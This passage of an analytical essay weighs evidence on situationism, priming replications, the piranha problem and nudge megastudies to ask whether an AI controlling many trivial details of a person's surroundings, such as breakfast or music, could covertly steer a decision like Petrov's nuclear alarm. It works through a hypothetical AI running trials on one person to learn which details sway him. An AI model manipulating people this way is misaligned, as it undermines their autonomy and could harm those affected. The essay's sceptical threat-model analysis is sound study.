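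Sreenivasan's reply defends the idea of a trait, but it doesn't make the seminarians any harder to steer. A person who could make all 100 of them late would still prevent 53 from helping, however philosophers describe their characters. To show that the situation has less leverage than this, a critic has to dispute the data.

His point about marginal behaviour is more helpful here. If finding a coin affects whether people pick up papers, that may be because so little depends on whether they do. People usually have more reasons to stick to a decision about a job, a marriage or a country.

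### Do the most troubling studies fail?

Alfano, once a supporter of situationism, disputes the data in *A plague on both your houses*. He distinguishes between two kinds of failure. Someone who gives in to temptation still acts for a reason, though a bad one, and philosophers since Aristotle have written a lot about such cases. But someone who behaves coldly because a hidden cue made her think of physical cold is not responding to a reason at all. If cases like hers were common, they would cast doubt on the idea that people act on reasons.

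Alfano argues that these more troubling findings have replicated worst. He criticises situationists for relying on a biased sample of studies. He criticises the defenders of virtue at least as harshly, because they could have pointed this out but instead redefined virtue until no experiment could count against it. He compares them to creationists who look for God in whatever science has not yet explained.

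The priming replications described earlier support him, but he is wrong that framing effects fail to replicate, since the first Many Labs project reproduced the effect in the disease problem. The Many Labs projects he cites also did not test the effects of dimes in telephone booths or smells in shopping malls. The reasons to doubt those two effects are small samples, old failed replications of the dime studies, and the poor record of similar findings.

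That record is worse than it looked when Doris wrote his book. Replication Index's *The (not so great) Power of Situational Manipulations in the Laboratory* argues that social psychologists exaggerated the power of situations for decades by running small experiments and reporting only the significant results. For comparison, it examines a preregistered 2018 paper by Van Dessel, Hughes and De Houwer, who trained people with a computer game in which a character's health depended on whether it approached healthy or unhealthy food. The average effect on attitudes and choices was d = 0.29, falling to d = 0.22 a day later. On the conversion used throughout, these effects would raise a 50% share to about 61% and 59%. The effect on what people ate was only just significant, in a study with 92 people per group. The game also showed people the consequences of eating badly, so it was more than a trivial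 cue.

### Checking the figures for situations and traits

Alfano also claims that eight features of situations together explain 24–74% of the variance in people's behaviour, whereas the main dimensions of personality explain 3–18%. The eight features come from a 2014 paper by John Rauthmann and colleagues, who gave them the acronym DIAMONDS: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. For example, a situation is high in duty if a job has to be done, and high in deception if somebody could be deceived. Alfano points out that all eight give people reasons to act.

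His two descriptions of the result are inconsistent. He says that the situational features explain "approximately twice" as much variance as traits, but the midpoints of his two ranges are 49% and 10.5%, a ratio of nearly five. The corresponding correlations, which are the square roots of variance explained, are about 0.49–0.86 for situations and 0.17–0.42 for traits. Their ratio is between two and three, so "twice" is more accurate for correlations than for variance.

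A larger difficulty is that the percentages relate one self-report to another. *Predicting Work-related Behaviour from Personality Traits and Situational Characteristics* (Wertheimer, 2022) explains that Rauthmann and colleagues used people's ratings of situations to predict their own reports of how they behaved. Ratings of duty went with reports of achievement, mating with romantic behaviour, and sociality with social interaction. Someone who describes an evening as romantic will probably describe their own behaviour that evening the same way, which is close to the near-tautologies Lakens described.

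A much larger study suggests that the links are weaker when the behaviours match the situations less closely. In *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues analysed reports from 15,221 people, mostly students, in 61 countries and Hong Kong. Each participant described a situation from the previous day, sorted statements about it by how well they fitted, and rated their own behaviour. The researchers used seven of the eight features and grouped the behaviours into three kinds: assertive and hard-working, playful and outgoing, and negative about oneself.

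The nine links predicted in advance averaged 0.19 on a scale comparable to a correlation, which means a typical link explains about 4% of the variance. The strongest, between unpleasant situations and less outgoing behaviour, was 0.28, which explains about 8%. If the seven features were unrelated, their separate contributions would add up to between 12% and 23% for the three kinds of behaviour. Even the highest total is just below the bottom of Alfano's range for situations.

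This is a rough check, because the features overlap and the studies measured different behaviours. Kuper and colleagues used short behaviour scales that were fairly unreliable, which weakens any correlation, and they describe the links between traits and behaviour as sizable too. Wertheimer, who analysed data from 256 South African students in the same international project, did find that situations predicted all seven of the work-related behaviours she chose, while traits were not strong predictors of particular ones. So situations may well predict what people do on one occasion better than traits do, but the 74% figure doesn't measure how much someone could change a person's behaviour by changing their situation.

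Both studies rely on self-reports. A cheerful person may enjoy a dinner that bores everyone else, then report that the dinner was pleasant and that she was playful. Kuper and colleagues mention research that reduces this problem by giving everyone the same situations or by asking other people to rate the behaviour. The results were broadly similar.

Alfano's point about reasons has a different problem. Psychologists distinguish the physical cues in a situation, such as a smell or the number of chairs, from its characteristics, which are what the situation means to the person in it. The DIAMONDS scheme covers only characteristics, so it shows that people respond to duties, threats and opportunities. It could not have shown that they also respond to smells, because nobody measured smells. Evidence against the influence of incidental details has to come from experiments that changed those details.

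### How small is a correlation of 0.3?

Doris returned to the argument in the 2022 essay collection *Character Trouble*. By then the reliability of individual studies was in question, so he added a second argument, based on the general size of effects in psychology. Romero's *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble* sets out and criticises this second argument.

Since the 1960s, researchers have found that measures of personality rarely correlate with behaviour in a particular situation at more than r = 0.30, which is a moderate effect at best by Cohen's convention. Doris argues that these correlations are too low to support the existence of robust traits, which would make people behave consistently enough to produce much higher ones. He doesn't expect better evidence, because effects above 0.3 are uncommon in this field, and the larger ones tend not to concern behaviour across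 different situations.

Romero agrees with much of this but objects to the labels. Cohen admitted that his cut-offs had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition" and invited readers to avoid using them if possible. Calling a correlation of 0.3 moderate because it falls in Cohen's moderate range adds no information. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides with an r of only 0.1 would be very important.

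Doris's defence is that Cohen's definition of a medium effect has a real basis, since Cohen meant it to be large enough for a reasonably sensitive observer to notice with the naked eye. Romero tests this against experiments in which people look at scatterplots and judge how strongly two quantities are related. They see little correlation below about 0.2, and they severely underestimate it between 0.2 and 0.6. An observer can therefore detect some effects that Cohen would call small, and will misjudge many that he would call large. People watching one another in daily life, without all the data in front of them, would presumably do worse.

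Comparing an effect with others in the same field doesn't justify the labels, because a ranking doesn't show whether any of the effects is large enough to matter. In social and personality psychology, an effect of 0.3 is probably towards the upper end of published results, and preregistered studies suggest that the true effects are smaller than the published ones.

The correlation is more informative when translated into behaviour. Suppose half of a group helps a stranger, and we divide the group into a more compassionate half and a less compassionate half. If the correlation between being in the more compassionate half and helping is 0.30, then 65% of that half will help, compared with 35% of the other. That 30-point gap is too small for anyone to rely on a compassionate person in every emergency, so Doris has a point about robust traits. But it is larger than most of the nudge effects described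 earlier, and large enough to be useful when deciding whom to ask for help.

The comparison with situations is awkward for situationists, because if a correlation of 0.30 is too small for traits to count as powerful, the average situational effect is too small as well. Wertheimer reports that classic experiments such as Milgram's found situational effects of r = 0.30 to 0.40, about the same as the figure for personality. A 2003 review of more than 25,000 social-psychology studies found an average situational effect of 0.21. In the example above, an effect of that size would mean that about 60% of one group helped and about 40% of the other. Published averages from that period are also likely to be too high.

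### What people expect

Romero finds a better argument in some of Doris's other remarks and calls it the disproportion thesis: traits influence behaviour much less than people expect, and situations much more. This would explain why Milgram's result is disturbing in a way that a correlation coefficient isn't. The thesis also doesn't depend on calling any effect large or small in itself, because it compares effects with what people expect.

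Testing the thesis would require measuring those expectations, which nobody has done for most of the relevant experiments. It's also unclear whose expectations should count. A philosopher who believes in virtue probably expects more from character than the average person does, and Romero suspects that his own expectations were always close to the situationists'. Expectations about traits are especially hard to compare with the evidence, because few people have a view on how large a correlation should be. Romero suggests that a more natural measure might be the share of participants who behaved as others had predicted.

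Milgram's experiment is the easiest case, since anyone can guess a percentage. Milgram asked 14 Yale psychology students beforehand, and on average they predicted that about 1% of the volunteers would give the strongest shock. In the version he first published, 65% did. That is far out of proportion to the prediction, but the situation included an authority who insisted that volunteers continue when they objected.

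People may overestimate the effect of small changes. DellaVigna and Linos found that people did so when judging the nudge units' trials. Most members of the Israeli parole boards made the opposite mistake by denying that the order of cases mattered. The clearest underestimate of the three concerns an authority's orders. Three examples can't establish a rule, but these don't support the idea that people generally underestimate trivial details.

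The surprising evidence that conduct depends on circumstances comes mostly from studies of social pressure and hurry, which gave people reasons to behave as they did. Readers of situationist philosophy may infer that conduct also depends on trivial details such as breakfast. That is the intuition behind the story of Petrov's porridge, and this evidence gives it little support.

### Weak traits and weak details

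Doris presents situations and traits as rival explanations, but whatever traits fail to explain isn't necessarily due to the situation. A correlation of 0.30 between a trait and behaviour accounts for 9% of the variance, and a situational effect of 0.21 accounts for about 4%. If the two are independent, they explain about 13% together and leave 87% unexplained. Even if traits were weaker than Doris thinks, that wouldn't make any particular feature of the surroundings stronger.

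Some of the remainder is measurement error. Some might come from interactions between traits and situations, as when a party cheers up one guest and exhausts another, but Kuper and colleagues found that such interactions were small. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Doris's choice between traits and situations omits motives, desires and intentions. The choice also omits knowledge, such as Petrov's understanding of how a real attack would begin. Neither a general trait such as courage nor anything in the room could have given him that.

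A person who wanted to change such a decision could try to use the factors that influenced behavior in these experiments, by making the officer hurry, surrounding him with colleagues who seemed unconcerned, or having a superior repeat an order. Each of these would take more power than controlling his breakfast, and he would probably notice. Incidental details may also account for part of the unexplained variance, but they would give her very little leverage if, like the porridge in the example of the 100 officers, they push some people one way and some the other.

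## Can many small influences add up to a large one?

Most of the details considered so far have little leverage individually, but an AI that ran a household could change many at once, including the breakfast, the lighting, the music and the wording of every on-screen message. Statisticians have shown that only a few independent influences on the same behaviour can be strong. Their argument does not rule out a large total effect from many weak influences if one controller can make them all favour the same decision.

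### Piranhas in a tank

*The Piranha Problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2025) examines research that credits many unrelated factors with large effects on the same behaviour. It argues that a few factors could have large and predictable effects, but not dozens. The title refers to the folk belief that if many piranhas are put in one tank, they will eat each other until few are left. Suppose that football results, shark attacks and hormones all had large effects on how people vote. The effect of a football result might then depend on whether there had been a recent shark attack or whether one of the candidates was a woman, and studies of different elections would get different answers.

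The simplest version of the argument concerns p possible causes of one outcome. If the causes are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of at least τ with the outcome, then

τ ≤ 1/√p

The proof starts by scaling every variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, reversing the sign of any cause that has a negative correlation with the outcome, and adding the causes together. The covariance between this sum and the outcome is the total of the separate correlations, which is at least pτ. Because the causes are uncorrelated, their variances add up to p, so the sum has a standard deviation of √p. Its correlation with the outcome is therefore at least pτ/√p, or τ√p. No correlation can exceed 1, so τ can't exceed 1/√p.

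At most 11 independent causes can therefore each have a correlation of 0.30 with the same outcome. For primes as strong as d = 0.40, the average in replications that involved an original author, the limit is 26. For influences of r = 0.02, it is 2,500. These limits are generous because they allow the causes to explain all the variance in the outcome. If incidental details together explained only 4% of the variance in a decision, at most four independent details could each have a correlation of 0.10 with it, or at most 100 could each have a correlation of 0.02.

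Correlated causes can exceed the limit. Tosh and colleagues show this with an outcome that is the sum of its causes. If there are 100 causes and each pair has a correlation of 0.09, each cause has a correlation of about 0.31 with the outcome. This exception does not apply to the priming experiments, because changing one cause at random removes its correlation with the other 99. The experimenter would then find a correlation of only about 0.03 between that cause and the outcome.

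Tosh and colleagues prove a similar limit that also covers nonlinear relationships. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A yes-or-no decision involves at most one bit of uncertainty, so no more than 100 independent details could each supply a hundredth of a bit about it.

### A hundred primes in a corridor

Participants in the walking study walked about 13% more slowly after reading words about old age. That does not sound absurd in itself, but if a few words can have this effect, many other things should be able to as well, such as the sound of the words, a ringing phone or a magazine on a nearby table. Tosh and colleagues imagine 100 such cues, each equally likely to speed a person up or slow them down.

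On a logarithmic scale, each cue raises or lowers a person's walking speed by 0.5 × log(1.13), or about 0.061. The variances of independent cues add, so the combined effect of 100 cues has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.061, or 0.61. Since e^0.61 is about 1.8, unnoticed cues would change walking speed by a factor of more than 1.8 about a third of the time. Someone who usually covered a corridor in 6.4 seconds would then take less than 3.5 seconds or more than 11.8. People's walking speeds plainly don't vary that much for no apparent reason.

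Tosh and colleagues see five ways to avoid this conclusion, but each creates a problem for the theory behind priming. The cues might interfere with each other, but then an effect of 13% in one experiment could be −18% in another, and nobody could rely on it. The effects might be much smaller. At 1% each, the factor of 1.8 falls to 1.05, but experiments with 30 people could never have detected effects that small. There might be only ten effective cues, which would bring the factor down to about 1.2, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence that a few words in a language exercise were among them. A few cues might have large effects and the rest almost none, in which case a cue picked at random will probably do nothing. Finally, many of the cues might be the same influence under different names.

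### Butterflies and buttons

A detail can greatly affect a decision without being useful for steering it, as the earlier comparison of Petrov's breakfast to a butterfly's wingbeat suggested. Gelman, one of Tosh's co-authors, draws a similar contrast in *More on the piranha problem, the butterfly effect, unintended consequences*. Research on priming treats a trivial detail more like a button, which has the same effect whenever somebody presses it.

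*The Piranha Problem* also quotes the consultant John Cook, who thinks that many people draw the wrong lesson from chaos. They hope to get the result they want by making a small change at the right place and moment. Cook suggests that changing the structure of the system may be more effective than adjusting its inputs. Defaults fit his advice, since they change how a choice works.

A reader of Gelman's blog raised a good objection. Thousands of things have large and predictable effects on whether people die, including cyanide, gunshots and high-speed crashes, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Gelman replied that these causes are rare and act immediately, so they seldom interfere with one another. Primes are common, and a person would encounter many of them together.

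His answer also makes clear that the theorem limits how strongly causes and outcomes are correlated as they happen to vary in the world, not what somebody could do by using a cause deliberately. For example, if a poison kills everybody who takes it, but only one person in 100,000 takes it and 1% of people die each year anyway, the correlation between taking it and dying is about 0.03.

### Setting every detail the same way

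The statistician Thomas Lumley makes a related point about medicine in *The piranha and the polypill*. A polypill combines low doses of several drugs, typically three for blood pressure and one for cholesterol, and is intended for nearly everyone above a certain age. If four ingredients each reduce the risk of a heart attack by 20%, a risk of 2% falls to 1.6%, 1.28%, 1.02% and finally 0.82%, so the four together prevent 59% of heart attacks.

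If half the population took just one of these drugs, the correlation between taking it and having a heart attack would be only about −0.015. The four drugs don't interfere with each other in the general population because hardly anybody takes all of them. Lumley thinks it is reasonable to assume that simple interventions can't have a very large total effect on social behaviour, but he points out that this is an assumption of the piranha argument and not a conclusion from it.

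An AI that controlled many trivial details would be in the position of a doctor prescribing a polypill. Neither Lumley nor Tosh and colleagues calculate what it could achieve, and the figures that follow are only an illustration. Suppose that 100 independent details each have two equally likely settings, and that each has a correlation of 0.02 with a person's inclination to choose some option. That corresponds to d = 0.04, the average effect that Maier and colleagues estimated for nudges. Then

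variance explained when the settings are left to chance = 100 × 0.02² = 0.04

shift when a controller sets every detail the same way = 100 × 0.02 = 2 standard deviations

When the details are left to chance, about half push in each direction and they mostly cancel out. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of only 0.2, and a researcher who measured all 100 could explain just 4% of the variance. If one controller sets them all to push the same way, their effects add up, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing the option to about 98%, and a 1% chance to about 37%.

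This is the best case for the idea that trivial details could give an AI great power, and it depends on several assumptions. The details must cause the decision, not merely be correlated with it. Their effects must add up. They must last until the person decides, so a breakfast at seven in the morning must still matter when an alarm sounds at midnight. The controller must be able to set all of them, and must know which way each one pushes. The total shrinks quickly when these assumptions fail:

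| Assumption | Total shift, in standard deviations | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 details work and their effects add up | 2.0 | 98% |
| The controller can set only 20 of them | 0.4 | 66% |
| The controller sets 40 of the 100 the wrong way | 0.4 | 66% |
| Each detail adds 5% less than the one before | 0.4 | 66% |
| Each detail has the average effect in independent priming replications (d = 0.002) | 0.1 | 54% |
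| The controller can set only 20 and sets eight of them the wrong way | 0.08 | 53% |

The priming replications don't settle whether many small influences can add up to a large one. The range around their average effect extended to d = 0.03, and 100 primes of that strength would produce a shift of 1.5 standard deviations if their effects added up. Experiments large enough to show that a single prime is useless can still leave open whether 100 of them would be useful together.

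Additivity is the hardest assumption to defend. In ordinary life the combined effect of these 100 details would stay within 0.4 standard deviations of its average about 95% of the time, so nobody has ever observed a person for whom all 100 pushed in the same direction. A shift of 2 standard deviations is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the data. Additivity also gives strange results with more details. If 1,000 details shared the same 4% of the variance, each would have a correlation of only 0.006, yet setting them all would move the outcome by 6.3 standard deviations. It is hard to believe that dividing the same influence into smaller pieces makes people so much easier to control. More likely, the effects stop adding up at some point.

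Tosh and colleagues consider a similar case with 20 causes, each strong enough to change the log-odds of a choice by 0.5. Switching all 20 from opposing the choice to favoring it would raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The researchers consider this unrealistic because nobody can predict an individual voter's or customer's behavior that accurately. But if the causes varied independently, all 20 would agree only about twice in a million cases, and most people's probabilities would fall between about 25% and 75%. Our inability to predict individuals with near certainty therefore doesn't refute the model. However, even that range would be surprisingly wide if it came entirely from trivial details, which is a better reason to doubt that 20 such details exist.

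### Trials that combined several nudges

Researchers can test whether influences add up by giving some people one nudge, some another and some both, but few studies have done this. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* distinguishes three possible results when each nudge works on its own. The pair is synergistic if its effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. It is weakly additive if its effect is larger than either one but smaller than their sum. It backfires if its effect is smaller than that of one of the nudges alone.

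One study tried to reduce household electricity use by combining moral appeals to use less power at peak times with reports comparing each household's total consumption to that of its peers. *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling* describes the two nudges as synergistic. *How employees can break out of their learning comfort zone* says only that neither crowded out the other, which is a more cautious claim because two nudges can avoid interfering with each other without strengthening each other. The same paper mentions a trial that encouraged farmers to adopt a smartphone app, in which two kinds of social message together had a significantly larger effect than either did alone.

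*Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021), the largest test of combinations, tested ways to get more parents in the Indian state of Haryana to have their children immunised. The team combined financial incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors" who spread the word, and varied the type or amount of each, which gave 75 combinations across 915 villages. The combination that looks best out of 75 usually owes part of its apparent success to luck, so the team merged versions that had similar effects, dropped those that had none, and then lowered the estimated effect of the best one.

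The best combination used incentives, reminders and ambassadors chosen because they were good at spreading information, and it raised immunisations by 44%. None of the three made the team's list of effective policies on its own, only in combination with the others. This is good evidence that influences can strengthen each other, but money, reminders and advice from a neighbour all help parents or give them reasons to act. The ambassadors also gave people something to talk about, so the effect could spread through a village. It is hard to see how a smell and a background colour could work together in the same way.

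Results from medical practices are less dramatic. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a trial with 158 clinicians and 4,131 patients who might benefit from cholesterol-lowering statins. A prompt that made clinicians choose whether to prescribe a statin, combined with monthly comparisons with their colleagues, raised prescriptions by 5.5 percentage points. Also texting patients before their appointment brought the increase to 7.2 points, but the extra 1.7 points could be due to chance because the ranges around the two estimates overlap considerably.

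*Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviews attempts to get clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. Nudges alone roughly doubled the odds of such a conversation, and nudges combined with other measures quadrupled them. But these figures come from different studies, and the teams that added other measures may have worked in places where improvement was easier.

In the most recent experiment, a combination of nudges did worse than one of those nudges alone. In *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* (Manhardt and Duane, 2026), 181 young adults opened up to ten boxes in sequence, each containing a different sum of money. At each box, they could accept the money or move on, but they couldn't go back. Some saw a counter of the boxes they had opened, some information about what other players did, and some a highlighted option. Others saw a combination of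 these or none of them.

Players who saw only the counter accepted $192.21 on average, the most of any group. Those who saw both the counter and the information about other players accepted $181.83, the least. With about 23 people in each of the eight groups, this is weak evidence that the two nudges interfered with each other. One test for interference just reached the usual threshold for significance and another fell short. But Manhardt and Duane found no sign of interference in when players stopped, which was the behaviour the nudges were meant to change.

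In the same experiment, the counter had the opposite effect to the one Manhardt and Duane expected, which may matter more to anyone who wants to steer people. They expected it to make players stop earlier by reminding them of the boxes they had given up. Instead, players opened about 1.2 more boxes, perhaps because they saw the counter as progress towards a goal. A controller who got the direction wrong for 40 of 100 equally strong details would lose four-fifths of the total effect.

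These trials combined only two or three kinds of nudge, so they can't show what 100 would do. If details interact as strongly as the methods in Haryana did, a controller would also have to know the effects of particular combinations. With 100 details that have two settings each, there are more than 10³⁰ possible combinations.

### Do small effects build up over time?

An AI might also repeat the same small influence every day. Psychologists disagree about how often repetition turns small effects into large ones. Funder and Ozer argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that an effect of r = 0.05 is very small when explaining a single event but can matter "in the not-very long run".

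Funder and Ozer's best example comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 how well a baseball player's skill predicts the result of one turn at bat. The correlation was only 0.056, which astonished him. But over a season of about 550 turns at bat, a regular player who gets a hit 30% of the time will have about 165 hits, compared with 110 for one who gets a hit 20% of the time. Their salaries differ by millions of dollars. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to a friendly student starting college. If her friendliness has a correlation of 0.05 with the success of each conversation, and she has 20 conversations a day, it should noticeably affect her popularity in less than a month.

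Drawing an analogy with genetics, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue in *Small Effects* that complex psychological phenomena probably have a great many causes, each with a small effect. This resembles the model of 100 weak details. If they are right, the failure to find strong incidental influences does not rule out weak ones.

*Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (Primbs, Pennington and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on the analogy with genetics. Geneticists have a finite list of genes that they can measure accurately, but psychologists have no complete list of influences and often measure them badly. Some small influences may have no effect because people don't perceive them. In large data sets, nearly everything is slightly correlated with everything else, and in some fields this background correlation may be as high as r = 0.10.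 A correlation of 0.02 between a detail and a decision would therefore be very poor evidence that the detail caused the decision.

Primbs and colleagues also object to using aspirin as proof that tiny effects matter. A bulletproof vest has a large effect on people who get shot, but a very small average effect in a population where hardly anyone gets shot. Aspirin similarly has a small average effect because most people who take it would never have had a heart attack. Psychologists usually study people they expect to respond, so a small average effect in their experiments is less likely to hide a large effect on a few people.

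Both sides accept that some effects accumulate, but the critics want evidence in each case. They point out that researchers who claimed that small effects of unconscious bias build up over time had neither demonstrated this nor explained how it would happen. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list processes that work against accumulation. People get used to a repeated stimulus, they resist influences that they notice, and their moods tend to return to their usual level after a change. Funder and Ozer also acknowledge several of these processes.

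Adding more of the same influence can also stop making much difference quite early. Anvari and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment in which Milgram had groups of people stand in the street and look up at nothing. Larger groups got more passers-by to look up, but increasing the group beyond five, to as many as 15, made little further difference. This is a fairly strong social influence, so it may not be a good model for background music. Still, it shows that someone who measured the effect of the first few people and multiplied could badly overestimate the effect of a larger group.

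Abelson's example also differs from Petrov's situation because Petrov had only one decision to make. A baseball season is the sum of 550 separate results, and a good player can fail in most of them and still have an excellent season. Repeated small influences could gradually change a person's habits or reputation, which might then affect a later decision. But the baseball example does not show that 550 small influences on one decision would add up.

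### One decision or a million

A small influence changes behaviour most, as noted earlier, when people are evenly divided. The odds of a choice with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. An effect of r = 0.05, or about d = 0.10, corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.18 in the log-odds. The same shift changes the probability by very different amounts:

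| Chance without the influence | Chance with it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% |

A controller would need about 26 influences of this size, all pushing the same way and adding up fully, to bring somebody from 99% down to 50%.

An influence of 4.5 percentage points is very valuable to someone who cares only about the total and not who changes their mind. Among a million voters who would otherwise split evenly, it moves 45,000 votes and turns a tie into a win by 90,000. But a controller who needs one particular person to decide a particular way, when that person is equally likely to go either way, would still fail almost half the time.

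Average effects do not show how the influence is distributed, either. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug that raises the survival rate from 30% to 55%. The drug might save 250 patients in 1,000 and make no difference to the rest, or it might save 350 and kill 100. As a rough starting point, Gelman and colleagues suggest assuming that half of people don't respond to a direct intervention and that 90% don't respond to marketing. A few people may therefore respond strongly even when the average effect is weak. A controller who could identify them would have far more leverage over them than the average suggests, and none over most others.

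Near-ties can matter a great deal to other people, even though the person deciding presumably finds both options about equally good. Petrov thought the attack was as likely as not to be real, and millions of lives depended on his decision.

A man who thinks an attack is as likely as not may still be very unwilling to help start a nuclear war, so Petrov's uncertainty about the missiles doesn't mean his decision was close. If that reluctance made him 99% likely to stay silent, an influence of r = 0.05 would have raised the chance that he reported the attack from 1% to 1.2%.

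## Could an AI work out which details sway a particular person?

An AI gains little from controlling many details if it doesn't know which way each one pushes the person it wants to influence. The simplest way to find out is to try each setting many times and see what the person does.

### Learning from one person

Suppose a man faces the same choice every day and picks each option half the time. An AI suspects that a certain song at breakfast raises the chance of one option to 51%, so it plays the song on randomly chosen days. Researchers usually want such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. By the standard formula, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

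n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities with and without the song, and 7.85 reflects the two error rates. For 51% and 50%, n is about 39,000. The AI needs that many decisions with the song and as many without it, which would take 215 years at one decision a day. Larger effects take much less time:

| Change from 50% | Decisions in each condition | Time at one decision a day |
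|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 | 215 years |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 8.6 years |
| 10 points | 385 | 2.1 years |
| 17 points | 130 | 8 months |

This standard suits a scientist better than a manipulative AI, which loses little by playing a useless song and so can act on a guess only slightly better than chance. If a detail made a difference of one percentage point, its better setting would be ahead after a year of daily decisions about 58% of the time. The AI could also vary 100 details independently and learn about all of them from the same decisions. In the earlier illustration, each of 100 details had a correlation of 0.02 with a person's inclination. After a year, the AI would have identified the better setting for about 62 of them and chosen the worse one for the other 38. If the effects added up fully, using these settings would raise a 50% chance to about 68%.

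This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the effects add up, which is doubtful, and that the man responds to the song in December as he did in January. Still, it suggests that an AI could learn most about small choices a person makes every day, such as whether to cook or order a takeaway.

An AI can't run trials on a decision that a person makes only once. An AI butler could have studied how breakfast affected Petrov's everyday choices, but it would have had to guess how the effect carried over to a nuclear alarm. Even if it had learned that porridge made him cautious, it would not have known whether caution would lead him to report the five missiles on his screen, as his orders required, or to keep quiet because a report could start a nuclear war.

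### The best of fifty guesses

An AI that serves many people can learn faster by pooling their decisions. One decision from each of 78,000 people gives as much information about a song's average effect as 215 years of one man's decisions. The AI could test many details this way and keep the one that works best.

But part of the apparent winner's lead would be due to luck, as with the best of the 75 combinations in Haryana. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose the AI tries 50 details on 1,000 people each, and none of the details has any effect. Chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best of the 50 would appear to add about 3.6 points.

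Now suppose the details do differ, and their true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the apparent winner would seem to add 4.2 points but would really add only 1.2. With 10,000 people for each detail, it would seem to add 2.5 points and really add 2.0, close to the 2.2 points that the best of the 50 adds. A large enough company could therefore overcome the winner's curse, provided some details have a real effect.

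Behavioural scientists have run searches of this kind with nudges. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once and measures the same outcome for each. The best-known one is *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), in which Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. They compared 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards with a control group that heard nothing further.

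The control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week. *What we learn when we test everything* (Collins, 2024) reports that 24 of the programmes had a statistically significant effect, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week. The best programme gave people a small bonus for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

The large sample left only about 1,000 people per programme, and Collins points out that the winner's effect was indistinguishable from those of about half the others. He describes the same problem in a trial of 19 text messages that encouraged 47,000 patients to get a flu vaccine. The messages raised vaccinations by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the results were consistent with all 19 being equally effective.

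*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain. Eight kinds of text message about a COVID-19 booster each raised vaccinations within 30 days by 0.95 to 1.20 percentage points, from about 5% without a message. The trial was large enough to rule out that all eight worked equally well, but the best beat the worst by only a quarter of a percentage point. Choosing a message at random would have achieved most of the best message's benefit.

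All the messages also gave patients a reason to act, if only by reminding them that a vaccine was available. Equally large trials of details such as colours or background music might well find even smaller differences.

### Predicting without a trial

If an AI could predict which details will work, it would not need to try them all. Human experts predict this poorly. In the gym study, behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople all overestimated the programmes' effects, and their forecasts were unrelated to which programmes did best. In the booster study, experts and laypeople expected the offer of a free ride to the pharmacy to beat the other messages. The offer added 0.97 points, slightly less than the standard reminder.

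The nudge professionals in DellaVigna and Linos' survey made more accurate forecasts, but they were predicting the average of many trials. A person can know that government letters usually add a percentage point or two without knowing which letter will add the most.

Language models can already match experts on some forecasts. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer survey questions as a representative range of Americans would. They gave some of these simulated people an experiment's treatment material and others its control material, then compared the answers to predict the treatment's effect. Across 476 effects from 70 preregistered survey experiments, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

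The version later published in Nature, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and reports accuracy similar to that of pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall of the results cannot fully explain the model's accuracy. However, it consistently overestimated effect sizes. On a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, its correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts. Matching experts may not help much in choosing between nudges, given how badly they forecast the gym programmes.

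GPT-4 is an old model, and better predictions are clearly possible. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model further on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. This brought its predictions for studies it had not seen 36% closer to the distribution of people's real answers. Simulated participants still can't safely replace real ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulation as unreliable, although the results sometimes come close to human behaviour.

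These results are impressive, but they offer a manipulator less than the correlation of 0.85 suggests. A model can achieve a high correlation by distinguishing strong treatments from weak ones, and correctly predicting that a detail will have no effect gives nobody any leverage. The experiments also measured what people said in surveys, and the model forecast average effects across a population. Predicting which of two messages will persuade more Americans is easier than predicting whether a message will persuade a particular person.

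### Matching the detail to the person

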